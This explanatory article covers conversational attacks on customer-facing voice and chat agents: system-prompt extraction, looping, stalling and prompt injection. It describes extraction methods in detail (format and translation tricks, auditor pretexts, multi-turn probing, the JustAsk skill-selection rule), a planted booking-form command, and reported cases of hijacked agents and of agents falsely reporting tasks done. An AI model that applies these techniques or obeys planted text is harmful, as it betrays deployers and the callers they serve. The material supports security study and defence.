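# Conversational Attacks on Deployed Voice and Chat AI Agents

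## How voice and chat agents work, and how a conversation can make them fail

A conversational AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it talk with people and take actions, such as looking up an account or ending a call. Businesses use these agents on phone lines and in support chats, and *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, counts them among the most widely spreading customer-facing uses of language models. The provider makes the model, and the deployer, usually a different business, builds it into a product. Some users try to break these agents through conversation alone. They can sometimes get an agent to recite its hidden instructions, repeat itself endlessly, or stop doing useful work while the line stays open.

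A hypothetical dental practice uses an AI agent to answer its phone and pays for enough capacity to handle two calls at once. The agent's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a deployer places before every conversation, is about a page long. It gives the opening hours and price list, forbids the agent from reading out its instructions or discussing one patient with another, and allows a 15 per cent discount for callers who say they may go elsewhere. The agent can look up a patient by name and date of birth, list free appointments, book one and hang up.

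One evening a man with no toothache calls and asks to hear the agent's instructions. The agent politely refuses, so he tries disguising the request in different ways. Then he gives unclear answers that make the agent ask for the same confirmation eleven more times. Finally, he tells a long story and keeps seeming about to book an appointment. A second caller like him would fill both lines, and a patient with a broken tooth would get the engaged tone.

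### One turn, step by step

How an agent works is easier to see in an ordinary call. For example, a patient who has lost a dental crown calls to ask whether anyone can see her on Thursday.

1. The program assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it replies: the system prompt, descriptions of the four tools, the conversation so far and the patient's latest words.
2. The model produces output. Here the output is a tool call, a structured request for Thursday's free appointments.
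3. The program carries out the request. It queries the practice's calendar and adds the result to the context.
4. The program runs the model again on the longer context. This time the output is a sentence offering 10:40 or 3:15.
5. The program checks whether to go round again. It finds text and no tool call, so it speaks the sentence and waits for the patient.

The check in the last step is simple. OpenAI's *Running agents* documents a toolkit that many deployers could use unmodified. In that toolkit, the turn ends when the model produces text of the expected type with no tool call, and the loop runs again when the model calls a tool. Anthropic describes the same loop for its own toolkit. Both companies let deployers cap the number of passes, and Anthropic also lets them cap spending.

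So the program checks the form of the output, but not whether it is useful. It accepts a sentence asking the caller to confirm his name for the eleventh time just as it accepts one offering an appointment. OpenAI's toolkit limits the number of passes only within a single run, from the caller's words to the agent's answer, so a caller who gets one pointless reply per exchange never reaches the limit.

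The context also grows with each exchange. Whether the deployer or the provider stores the conversation, the earlier exchanges go back to the model before each new reply, so what the man said in the first minute is still in the context in the ninth.

A deployer's system prompt can make an agent more likely to comply before a call even begins. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026), a framework for testing voice agents by attacking them, includes the system prompt of a mock bank agent. The prompt lists seven functions, sets out an identity check, and several times tells the agent never to refuse help or send a customer elsewhere. A business that wants its callers served has good reason to give such instructions, but they also help a caller who wants to take up the agent's time.

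### What a voice agent adds

A cascaded voice agent turns speech into text, passes the text to a language model and speaks the model's written reply. A speech-native agent takes in audio and produces audio directly. Most practical systems are cascades, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), because developers can build and replace each stage separately. However, each stage adds delay.

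The two designs also differ in what reaches the model and what the deployer can inspect. In a cascade, a whisper and a shout may reach the model as the same words. In their survey *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that reducing speech to text discards intonation and overlapping speech but leaves intermediate results in which engineers can locate errors. A speech-native model can keep the acoustic cues, but its decisions are less visible. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends the cascade to deployers who want to run policy checks on the text before the agent speaks. A separate filter or model that runs such checks is called a guardrail.

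The designs are starting to overlap. OpenAI's GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, but it hands reasoning and tool use to a separate model in the background. A caller is therefore dealing with two models, and the deployer writes instructions for both.

Any phone agent also has to determine when the caller has finished speaking. The surrounding program, the speech model or both do this, depending on the design. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) measured what a caller experiences with two cascades and GPT-Live. A program played recordings of one speaker to all three systems, in 77 calls each, with the same system prompt and tools. The median wait for a substantive answer was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds with the cascades and 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live.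 A tool call added about a second with each system, more than any difference between the designs.

People usually leave less than a fifth of a second between turns, but pauses that would be odd between humans are normal on these systems. Silence alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stalled. The tests left out the telephone network, which could lengthen the waits. Turn-taking can also fail in more serious ways. In the same tests, a cascade took a murmured "ok" for consent to a deal.

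### One sequence of text, with priorities learned in training

The model receives the practice's instructions and the caller's words as a single sequence of tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes. Markers divide the sequence into roles, such as system, user and tool result. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines a model's context as a time-ordered list of messages, each with a level of privilege.

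Providers want the model to resolve conflicting instructions by rank. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order used at OpenAI, in which the provider's system messages come first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's, then whatever tools return. The paper's rule starts with all possible replies and works down the ranks, keeping only the replies that also satisfy each rank's instructions. If no replies would remain, it ignores that rank's instructions and moves on. Under this rule, the dentist's agent should speak Spanish if a caller asks, because a Spanish reply can also satisfy the practice's instructions. It should refuse to read its system prompt aloud, because no reply can satisfy both that request and the practice's instructions.

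The model learns this rule as a strong tendency, and no code in the program enforces it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two ways the model learns it. Providers deliberately train models to favour higher ranks, and ordinary training conversations strengthen the habit because the replies in them nearly always obey the system prompt.

A programmer can send a query and a customer's text to a database separately, so that the database never executes the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation because they only predict the next token. The telephone network once had the same weakness. In the 1960s, callers could get free calls with a 2,600-hertz whistle because the switches took commands from the same line that carried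 voices. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Nobody has found a way to do the same for a language model, which is useful precisely because the text it reads changes what it does.

Training a model against simulated attacks can make it more robust. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against an automated attacker that kept revising its messages. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against human testers who adapted as they went, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, which still leaves roughly one failure in eight. Such training can also teach a model to refuse anything that mentions a password, because refusing scores well on secrecy. Guo and colleagues added harmless requests to the training to discourage this.

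OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its ranking of instructions as a target rather than a guarantee and acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed a user's request over the system prompt.

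Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for such failures. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They then marked an entire conversation, including a model's written reasoning, as the user's words. The style of the reasoning outweighed the marker, and the classifiers still scored it at 85 per cent as the model's own and 2 per cent as the user's.

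The same confusion affected the models' behaviour. Attacks that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61 per cent of the time, but the rate fell to 10 per cent when the researchers rewrote them in another style and kept the argument intact. These attacks sought harmful content, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an attack on a dentist's phone agent would succeed. The mechanism is more general, because any caller can choose the style in which he speaks.

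Ye and colleagues go further and argue that current defences mostly memorise known attacks. Guo and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, because their model also improved on kinds of attack it had not been trained on.

### Disclosure, looping and stalling

Disclosure means that an agent reveals its system prompt, word for word or in substance, or other internal details that the deployer meant to keep private. Obtaining the system prompt is called prompt extraction. An agent can guard its prompt and still disclose a lot. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a support assistant that refused every direct question about itself but revealed its tool calls, internal documents and safety-filter output when asked for a different output format.

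An agent loops when it repeats replies, tool calls or whole exchanges without an effective stopping point. It stalls when it stops making progress in other ways, through silence, endless reasoning, needless refusal or off-task talk. The dentist's caller caused a loop with his confirmations and a stall with his story. Li and colleagues class both as "resource abuse", a category that runs from repeated balance checks to questions unrelated to the agent's job.

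Unlike most jailbreaks, the three failures don't require harmful content. A jailbreak gets a model past its safety rules, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. A dentist's agent breaks no such rule when it reads out its discount policy or chats about football for an hour.

Prompt injection is input that the model treats as an instruction with more authority than its source has. It is direct if the user supplies it in the conversation, and indirect if it is in material the agent retrieves. For example, an attacker who never rings the dentist could type a command into the "reason for visit" box of the online booking form, and the agent might obey it days later while looking up that patient for somebody else.

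Researchers define "prompt injection" differently. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term only for tool results that override the user, while Ye and colleagues include users who imitate a higher-ranking role. Some conversational attacks fit neither definition. For example, the man with the long story claims no authority and relies on the agent to keep listening.

### Who attacks, and what it costs

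The attacker is an ordinary user. He can speak or type, stay silent, play a recording, or hang up and try again, and he can adapt to the agent's replies. He has no access to the program's code, the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the system prompt or the documents the agent consults. Li and colleagues tested agents under much the same limits, using a second language model as the caller. It made 250 calls to each model tested, with up to ten exchanges per call, and chose each line based on the conversation so far.

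Pranksters want a story to tell, like the person who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar. Fraudsters want money. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares a support agent to a human clerk who can issue refunds and must expect some customers to lie to get them. A competitor might want the agent's instructions. Some agents also place calls, and people who never asked to be called have a motive to waste the agent's time.

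Security testers use the same methods with permission or for a reward. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, earned over $50,000 from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots. One of his techniques relied on forged email addresses as well as conversation. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Zhang's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, presents a tool that phones voice agents, speaks attack scenarios to them and searches the transcripts for signs that an attack succeeded.

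The harm from disclosure depends on what the prompt contains. For the dentist, the harm is that every caller will now ask for the discount. The agent that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested negotiates freight rates, and its most sensitive fact is the highest price it may pay. They kept that figure out of the prompt and put it inside a function that returns only "accepted" or "rejected", so the model could not recite it.

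Looping directly costs the deployer money. An attack that runs up the deployer's bill while the service stays up is called a denial of wallet. The model rereads the conversation before each reply, so the total text it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges. A call of forty exchanges involves about four times as much reading as a call of twenty, though a provider may charge less for text it has already processed.

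A stalled agent may add little to the deployer's computing bill but lose a good deal of business if other callers cannot get through. An agent can also fail people who mean no harm. In *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, Corbeels (2026) uses a stroke patient's failed calls to argue that a business needs a way to pass callers to a human before it lets an AI receptionist answer the phone.

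## Three views of what these failures show

People who work on these failures, such as an agent reading out its instructions, disagree about why they happen and therefore about what a deployer should do. Some treat them as defects of particular products, which suggests asking the provider for a fix. Others trace them to the way language models work, which suggests waiting for a different kind of model. A third group expects that callers will sometimes deceive any agent, and wants to limit the harm by reducing what the agent can give away. Most of this debate has been about prompt injection, so applying it to loops and stalls takes some extra steps.

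### Defects of particular products

On the product view, a successful attack is a bug that someone reports and the vendor fixes, which makes the next model harder to attack. In 2026, for example, researchers found a way to recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told the companies and could then no longer make the attacks work, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who has written more than 160 blog posts on prompt injection.

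Vendors also look for bugs themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects the Atlas browser's agent, which can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacker drafts a malicious message, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it based on how the agent reasoned and acted. In one attack, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes that its own attacker will find the weak points first.

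Some of the strongest claims of success come from Anthropic's staff. In July 2026 Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Cat Wu said of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a test with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The agents ran in auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action before the agent takes it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in the test. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar said the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

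A public contest had a similar result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions telling it never to reveal credentials or carry out commands in response to an email.

If a good model with a short set of rules can hold off 2,000 people, an agent that gives in to the first caller may be badly built. The documentation for OpenClaw, a framework for running personal AI agents, warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack, and advises users to keep secrets out of prompts and give tools only to agents that run on the best current models. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a program to extract hidden instructions from 41 models and found large differences between them. The program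 needed an average of 4.8 turns with 12 models whose vendors keep the weights private, and 1.3 turns with six that hobbyists and small groups had modified.

Other failures can be explained without a theory of language models. In June 2026, reports emerged that hackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, because Meta had given the bot the power to bypass the normal recovery process.

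Even if the 720 test attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, and a real attacker who finds something that works will repeat it. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where one success could do irreversible damage. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that beat auto mode in about 80 per cent of attempts. He got the agent to run a malicious file without it ever obeying a planted instruction, so the result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's.

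A bigger difficulty is that these tests only partly resemble a phone call. The hostile text was in material the agent read while working for someone other than the attacker, and the agent could do its job while ignoring that text. The dentist's agent can't ignore the caller, because its job is to help the caller.

### A weakness in how language models work

On the structural view, a patch fixes one failure but not its cause, which is that the model processes its instructions and the caller's words as one stream.

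David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for his benefit. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. SQL injection, a type of database attack, peaked around 2010 and is now rare because developers began sending commands separately from customers' text. David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have such a fix. He warns that businesses could face a similar wave of breaches if they build language models into their products without allowing for this.

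*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. The paper proves that nobody can perfectly prevent prompt injection in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. The proof combines three results:

1. Once the model has converted all text into the same kind of numerical representation, it can't reliably recover where each piece came from.
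2. Untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does next.
3. Training uses a finite number of examples, but a request has infinitely many rewordings, so training can't guarantee that the model will treat them all alike.

The theorem only rules out a model that resists every attack. It would hold even for a model that fell for one attack in a million, a failure rate that a dentist could accept. It also doesn't cover a model with separate channels for instructions and data, so complete resistance might still be possible with that design. The paper compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a bug that lets attackers overwrite parts of a program's memory. Engineers took decades to contain buffer overflows, first with layers of partial defences and eventually with programming languages that prevent them.

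The work of Ye and colleagues suggests that the models they tested are far from reliable at recognising the source of a planted command. A model that could do this would resist the command however it was worded, whereas one that has only memorised familiar attacks may fail against a new one. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the researchers' classifiers found the least confusion between roles to 70 per cent where they found the most. Ye and colleagues expect defence to remain a game of "whack-a-mole" until models can tell the roles apart.

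Zheng and colleagues provide evidence for both this view and the product view. They compared their program with three older extraction methods that each follow a fixed strategy. From the easiest to the hardest of four models, the older methods' accuracy fell by 22 to 41 per cent. The new program chose each approach based on earlier replies, and its accuracy fell by only 3 per cent. The hardest model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so the figures are better evidence of the advantage of adapting than of how well current models hold up.

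The structural view also points to training for helpfulness. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan compare a language model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant. A worker who gets a strange request can say he needs to ask his boss, but a language model tends to decide for itself because its developers trained it to give answers and to please. The essay repeats a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. Like the man who keeps the dentist's agent talking, that customer claimed no special authority.

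Schneier and Raghavan write that vendors can block particular attack techniques but that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". They don't know whether a future model could be immune to such attacks while still taking trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel.

Even OpenAI, the company behind the Atlas programme, writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to keep making attacks more difficult and expensive.

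### An employee whom customers can deceive

The containment view starts from the fact that employers already know how to manage workers who may believe a lie. Businesses have never stopped scams, but they still let people answer the phone. Schneier and Raghavan recall a man who called fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their staff.

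OpenAI made this argument in March 2026, after finding that the most effective attacks on its agents increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking rules. One email, which worked in half of the tests, was written as a routine follow-up about staff records and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to handle them. To catch such an email, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to do so.

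OpenAI therefore recommends that deployers ask what controls a human in the same job would work under, and build those. For example, a refund clerk's payment system can limit how much any one customer gets. OpenAI still expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues for a stricter approach in which the surrounding system treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate component would check every action the model requests against a policy that nothing the model reads can loosen. If the component blocks a forbidden action, the researchers count no security violation, whether the request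 arose from deception, an error or a misaligned goal. They analysed eleven real attacks on agents and argue that established security principles could have prevented them.

For the dental practice, this could mean a program that refuses to open a patient's record until the caller has confirmed a code sent to the patient's phone. Even if the agent accepted the caller's story, it could not read him the record without that code. David C passes on a rule for setting such limits: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent could do for a caller only what the caller is entitled to do himself.

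The containment view is less useful when the conversation itself causes the harm. The controls in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* apply where an agent reads files, runs commands, uses a network or changes stored data, but a caller can tie up the line without the agent doing any of these. The practice could end every call after ten minutes, but this would also cut off a frightened patient with a complicated problem. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can reliably verify that a policy captures what its writers intended.

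Many people in this debate hold more than one of these views. David C and Willison accept the structural diagnosis and recommend containment. OpenAI patches its models, concedes that patching will never be complete, and limits what a deceived agent can do.

### Fundamental and contingent failures

The three views may also fit some failures better than others. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into contingent ones, which better engineering can probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different architecture. The distinction is based on two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, chat channels and extensive control over their own computers. The boundary isn't always clear, and a single problem can be partly contingent and partly fundamental.

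Shapira and colleagues share the structural view of prompt injection. They class it as fundamental and argue that it would remain so even if developers added user authentication.

Disclosure failures have both layers. Engineers can give an agent a private workspace and stop the program from copying sensitive material into files or messages. But the agent may still reveal something because it doesn't keep track of who can see what. One agent in the study announced in a public channel that it would reply only by email. In the dentist's case, the practice can take the discount policy out of the system prompt. The deeper layer concerns whatever must stay in the prompt. The agent may refuse to read that material out and then explain it to a caller who asks indirectly.

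Shapira and colleagues don't mention looping by name when they discuss fundamental and contingent failures. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute it to the agents' lack of a "self-model", meaning that the agents didn't recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to hand it back. An agent asked to monitor something might start a process with no stopping condition and report that the job was done. The researchers suspect that better software around the model may not be enough to fix this. But looping is clearly also partly contingent, because that software can count repeated requests. A limit of three identical requests would have ended the dentist's confirmations at the third, even if the model never detected the repetition.

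The paper doesn't treat stalling as a separate problem, so its place has to be inferred from similar cases. One agent went silent when a conversation turned to Hong Kong politics, because the model provider's service cut off the reply with an "unknown error". This failure is contingent, since the provider could change it. A caller who always seems about to book an appointment is a deeper problem, because the agent would have to judge that the booking will never come. A human receptionist might also take some time to realise this.

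The study's set-up gives the product view some support. The agents had unrestricted command-line access and no limits on tool use. An agent that can only look up patients, list and book appointments, and hang up cannot start an endless background process.

Schneier and Raghavan divide the causes differently. They describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, but think resisting prompt injection requires fundamental scientific advances. They say language models lack the human reflex to pause and reconsider when something feels wrong, and call this lack "a deficiency in engineering". Shapira and colleagues suspect a very similar gap may go deeper than the software around the model. The disagreement matters most for loops and stalls, where the agent's main mistake is to carry on.

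### What each view predicts

The views lead to different predictions that researchers can check. Proponents state some of these predictions outright, and their arguments imply the rest.

| Question | Product view | Structural view | Containment view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attacks carry over from one system to another? | Seldom to a well-built system. Success depends on the quality of the model and the care of the deployer. | A particular wording may fail elsewhere, but the same type of attack works once the attacker adapts it. | Often enough that every deployer should plan for it. The harm depends on what each agent can do. |
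| Do fixes last? | Yes, and each new attack is harder to find. | The reported wording stops working, and another takes its place. | Attackers get round changes to the model, but limits in ordinary code hold unless they contain a bug. |
| Why do agents loop and stall? | The deployer left out a limit that the framework offers. | The model doesn't recognise that it is getting nowhere. | The model will sometimes fail in this way, so the program has to stop it. |
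| Are limits outside the model enough? | They are good practice, and better models will depend on them less. | They reduce the damage but can't cover everything the agent must be free to say. | Yes for most serious harms, provided that the deployer chooses the right limits. |

Some results, such as a reported attack no longer working, would fit both the product view and the structural view. A better test is to tell attackers about the fix and measure how much effort they need to reach the same goal by another route. OpenAI expects that effort to keep rising. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* asserts that attackers have kept succeeding without substantially more effort.

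Transfer is also hard to interpret. An attack that works on models from two companies may exploit something common to all language models, or the companies may have trained their models on similar data. Repeating the test on a model with an enforced separation between instructions and data would help distinguish these explanations.

A test of the containment view would have to measure how much harm callers do, as well as how often they fool the agent. If callers often fool an agent but get nothing of value, the limits are working. The test should also count the harm the limits themselves cause, such as the number of genuine patients the agent cuts off.

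## Can an agent keep its instructions secret?

An agent has to read its system prompt to follow it. The dentist's agent can offer a 15 per cent discount to callers who might go elsewhere only if that rule is in its context when it replies. The same model then generates the words the caller hears. Unless the deployer has added a guardrail that recognises the rule in the agent's speech, only the model's training and the prompt itself make it less likely to reveal the rule.

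### Why requests for the prompt succeed

Providers train models to refuse when a user asks for the system prompt, but a user can also ask for it indirectly. The user can ask the agent to write out its settings as a data file, translate everything above the user's first message into French, continue a set of instructions after being given the opening, or explain what principles guide its work. A full and honest answer to any of these requests would contain the prompt or a close paraphrase.

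Such requests exploit two weaknesses, according to Zheng and colleagues, who take the distinction from a 2023 analysis of why safety training fails. The first is unfamiliarity. A model may refuse a request in plain English but comply when the same request arrives in code, in another language or as a form to fill in, because its training included few examples of refusing requests presented in those ways. The second is a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training in secrecy. This can arise even when the model interprets the request correctly, for example when a caller says he is an auditor with a deadline, or praises the agent and offers something in return.

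More varied training examples should help with unfamiliar formats. Persuasion is probably harder to train against, because honest callers also have deadlines and give compliments. Requests for self-description are harder to classify. Zheng and colleagues count them as persuasion, but a model might answer because describing itself doesn't resemble the disclosures it learned to refuse.

Over several turns, an attacker can ask for the agent's name, then its general principles, then the details of its instructions. The attacker can also make a false claim about the instructions and wait for the agent to correct it. Language models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, so a partial answer makes a fuller one more likely.

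A patient attacker can infer an agent's instructions without mentioning them. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of the main risks in language-model applications, notes that users can work out many of an application's rules by watching how it responds. For example, someone could call a dentist's AI agent twice, mention a cheaper practice only on the second call, and compare the replies to learn the discount policy without asking a suspicious question. Researchers have automated this approach by training models to reconstruct prompts from ordinary replies.

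### How JustAsk works

Early automated attacks mostly followed a fixed plan. Raccoon, a 2024 benchmark, replays a catalogue of handwritten requests. PLeak, also from 2024, refines its queries on a substitute model before sending them to the target. JustAsk, the adaptive program that Zheng and colleagues ran against 41 models in January 2026, began with a simpler experiment. The researchers asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it complied at once, but its subagents, which handle narrower jobs such as searching files, refused the same request. The researchers then told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy, and it talked the subagents into disclosing their prompts too. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

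JustAsk has a list of 28 techniques, called skills. Fourteen fit in a single message, of which six use unfamiliar formats or framings and eight use persuasion. The other 14 are plans for longer conversations, split evenly between the two approaches. The researchers wrote the list by hand, and it doesn't change during an attack. They call the program "self-evolving" because it learns which skills work on a particular model.

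To pick its next skill, *s*, the program uses a rule from the mathematics of gambling on slot machines with unknown odds:

UCB(*s*) = r̄ₛ + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*ₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the skill's success rate so far, *n*ₛ is the number of times the program has tried it, and *N* is the number of attempts across all skills. The constant *c*, which JustAsk sets at √2, determines how strongly the program favours skills it has rarely tried. The program always picks the skill with the highest total.

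For example, suppose the program has made ten attempts. One skill worked in three of five tries, so it scores 0.60 plus a bonus of 0.96, or 1.56. Another failed in its only try, so it scores zero plus a bonus of 2.15. The program therefore tries the second skill again, because one failure is little evidence that it will fail again.

Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 models, with up to 20 attempts on each. Allowing repeated attempts explains little of this result, since the first attempt succeeded on 85 per cent of the models. A single request for self-description was enough for 33 of them, and the other eight, mainly OpenAI's GPT models, required a longer conversation.

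The rule made more difference in a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, in which the researchers knew the true prompt. With five attempts, JustAsk produced a text that scored 0.867 for similarity to that prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that chose skills at random needed ten attempts to do as well. With only three attempts, however, JustAsk scored 0.756, lower than the 0.801 scored by an agent that asked for the prompt without using any of the skills.

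### What success on 41 models means

For most of the 41 models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with, so they measured consistency instead. JustAsk repeated a skill to see whether the model gave a similar answer, then tried a different skill and compared again. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, scored the similarity in each comparison. An extraction counted as a success if the two scores averaged at least 0.7.

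At a threshold of 0.75, 37 of the 41 models would have counted as successes, compared with 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85. But raising the threshold wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

In the paper's worked example, two replies score 0.891, which counts as a pass. In them, a model names its developer, says it is helpful, safe and honest, and mentions that it refuses harmful or illegal requests. Almost any commercial assistant could give both replies without a system prompt.

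Eleven of the models that passed named a company other than their own developer. Baidu's ERNIE attributed itself to "OpenCore AI" and passed with a score of 0.746. StepFun's Step3 named three different developers, depending on how the question was worded, and still passed with 0.770. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on text generated by other companies' models. If so, a model's account of its own instructions could also come from its training data.

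Zheng and colleagues also graded the texts they recovered. One, from xAI's Grok, was verbatim, 12 contained specific rules and a detailed structure, and 28 offered little beyond the model's identity and generic principles. The records behind the scores are a little unclear, because according to a caption two models have a recorded score for repeating a skill, but the table below it lists a score for every model.

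### Whether there was a prompt to extract

JustAsk reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Developers who use a model this way normally write their own system prompt, so a model that receives only the attacker's message has no hidden prompt to reveal unless the provider or OpenRouter adds one. Zheng and colleagues don't report checking whether each model had a hidden prompt.

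Some providers add a hidden system prompt of their own. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface and got the right answer, although he had not supplied it. When he instructed the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, reproduces what the poster says is the hidden prompt, which contains two dates and an instruction to avoid heavy formatting. A later version, reproduced in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, adds advice on length and tone.

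These messages look very different from what JustAsk reported. It got GPT-5.2-Codex, a later OpenAI model, to produce a statement of identity, core principles, an order of priorities, constraints and standard wording for refusals. OpenAI may have given that model a longer message. But a model can also learn such principles in training and describe them when asked, in which case JustAsk obtained the model's description of itself rather than a message from OpenAI.

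Two of the longer conversations make this explanation more plausible. GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns to produce a result, and in the last turn the program asked it for a complete template as a fictional example. The researchers took the fictional template to mirror the real prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised one of the program's appeals as manipulation and denied having a document that it could quote, which was true if it had no hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues still counted this conversation as a success because of the principles the model described later.

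They acknowledge that consistency measures agreement, not accuracy. They defend it mainly on the grounds that, in conversations where they knew the prompt, consistency had a 0.94 correlation with similarity to the true text. That is useful evidence about models that have a prompt, but it doesn't show how a model without one would score. The result for the 41 models is therefore much better evidence that models will describe themselves than that they will disclose hidden text.

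### Tests against known prompts

The evidence is stronger where the extracted prompt could be compared with a copy of the real one. Outsiders had recovered Claude Code's prompts by decompiling Anthropic's distributed software. The prompt that JustAsk extracted for one subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled text, and both contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to one that xAI had published. The extracted text included the name of a paid subscription and the tags that marked the policy section, details that a model would be unlikely to invent.

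Results were more mixed for two other programming agents with public source code. JustAsk scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, with 15 attempts at each.

The comparison with older attacks also looks less one-sided in absolute terms. JustAsk lost little accuracy between the easiest and the hardest model, partly because it did worse on the easy ones. On DeepSeek V3, Raccoon's catalogue scored 0.950 and JustAsk 0.752. Raccoon also did better on Gemini Flash and matched JustAsk on Claude Sonnet 4. JustAsk was ahead only on GPT-4o, by 0.727 to 0.701. An attacker might do best to try the catalogue first and adapt if it fails. When Zheng and colleagues added Raccoon's requests to JustAsk's list, the combination equalled or beat every older method on five deployed assistants.

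Attackers can recover the substance of some real prompts, and a deployer would be unwise to assume their own is an exception. The tests with known prompts are too few to support a claim about every model.

### Longer prompts and filtered replies

Extracting the prompt from many deployed agents is harder than extracting it from a bare model, because the prompt may run to thousands of tokens and the surrounding program may show the user only a finished answer or an action. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these differences protect a prompt.

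An older attack became less accurate as system prompts became longer and more structured, in a test on 150 prompts ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. Its accuracy fell again when a script removed the model's reasoning and tool calls from each reply, leaving only the final answer.

Their own attack, ExtraHerO, recovers some of the lost accuracy by working on one part of the prompt at a time:

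1. It starts from a template of a typical system prompt, with sections for the agent's role, tools, procedures and reply format.
2. One language model writes a query about a section and sends it to the target.
3. A second model compares the reply with the template, updates its guess at the hidden text and describes what is still missing.
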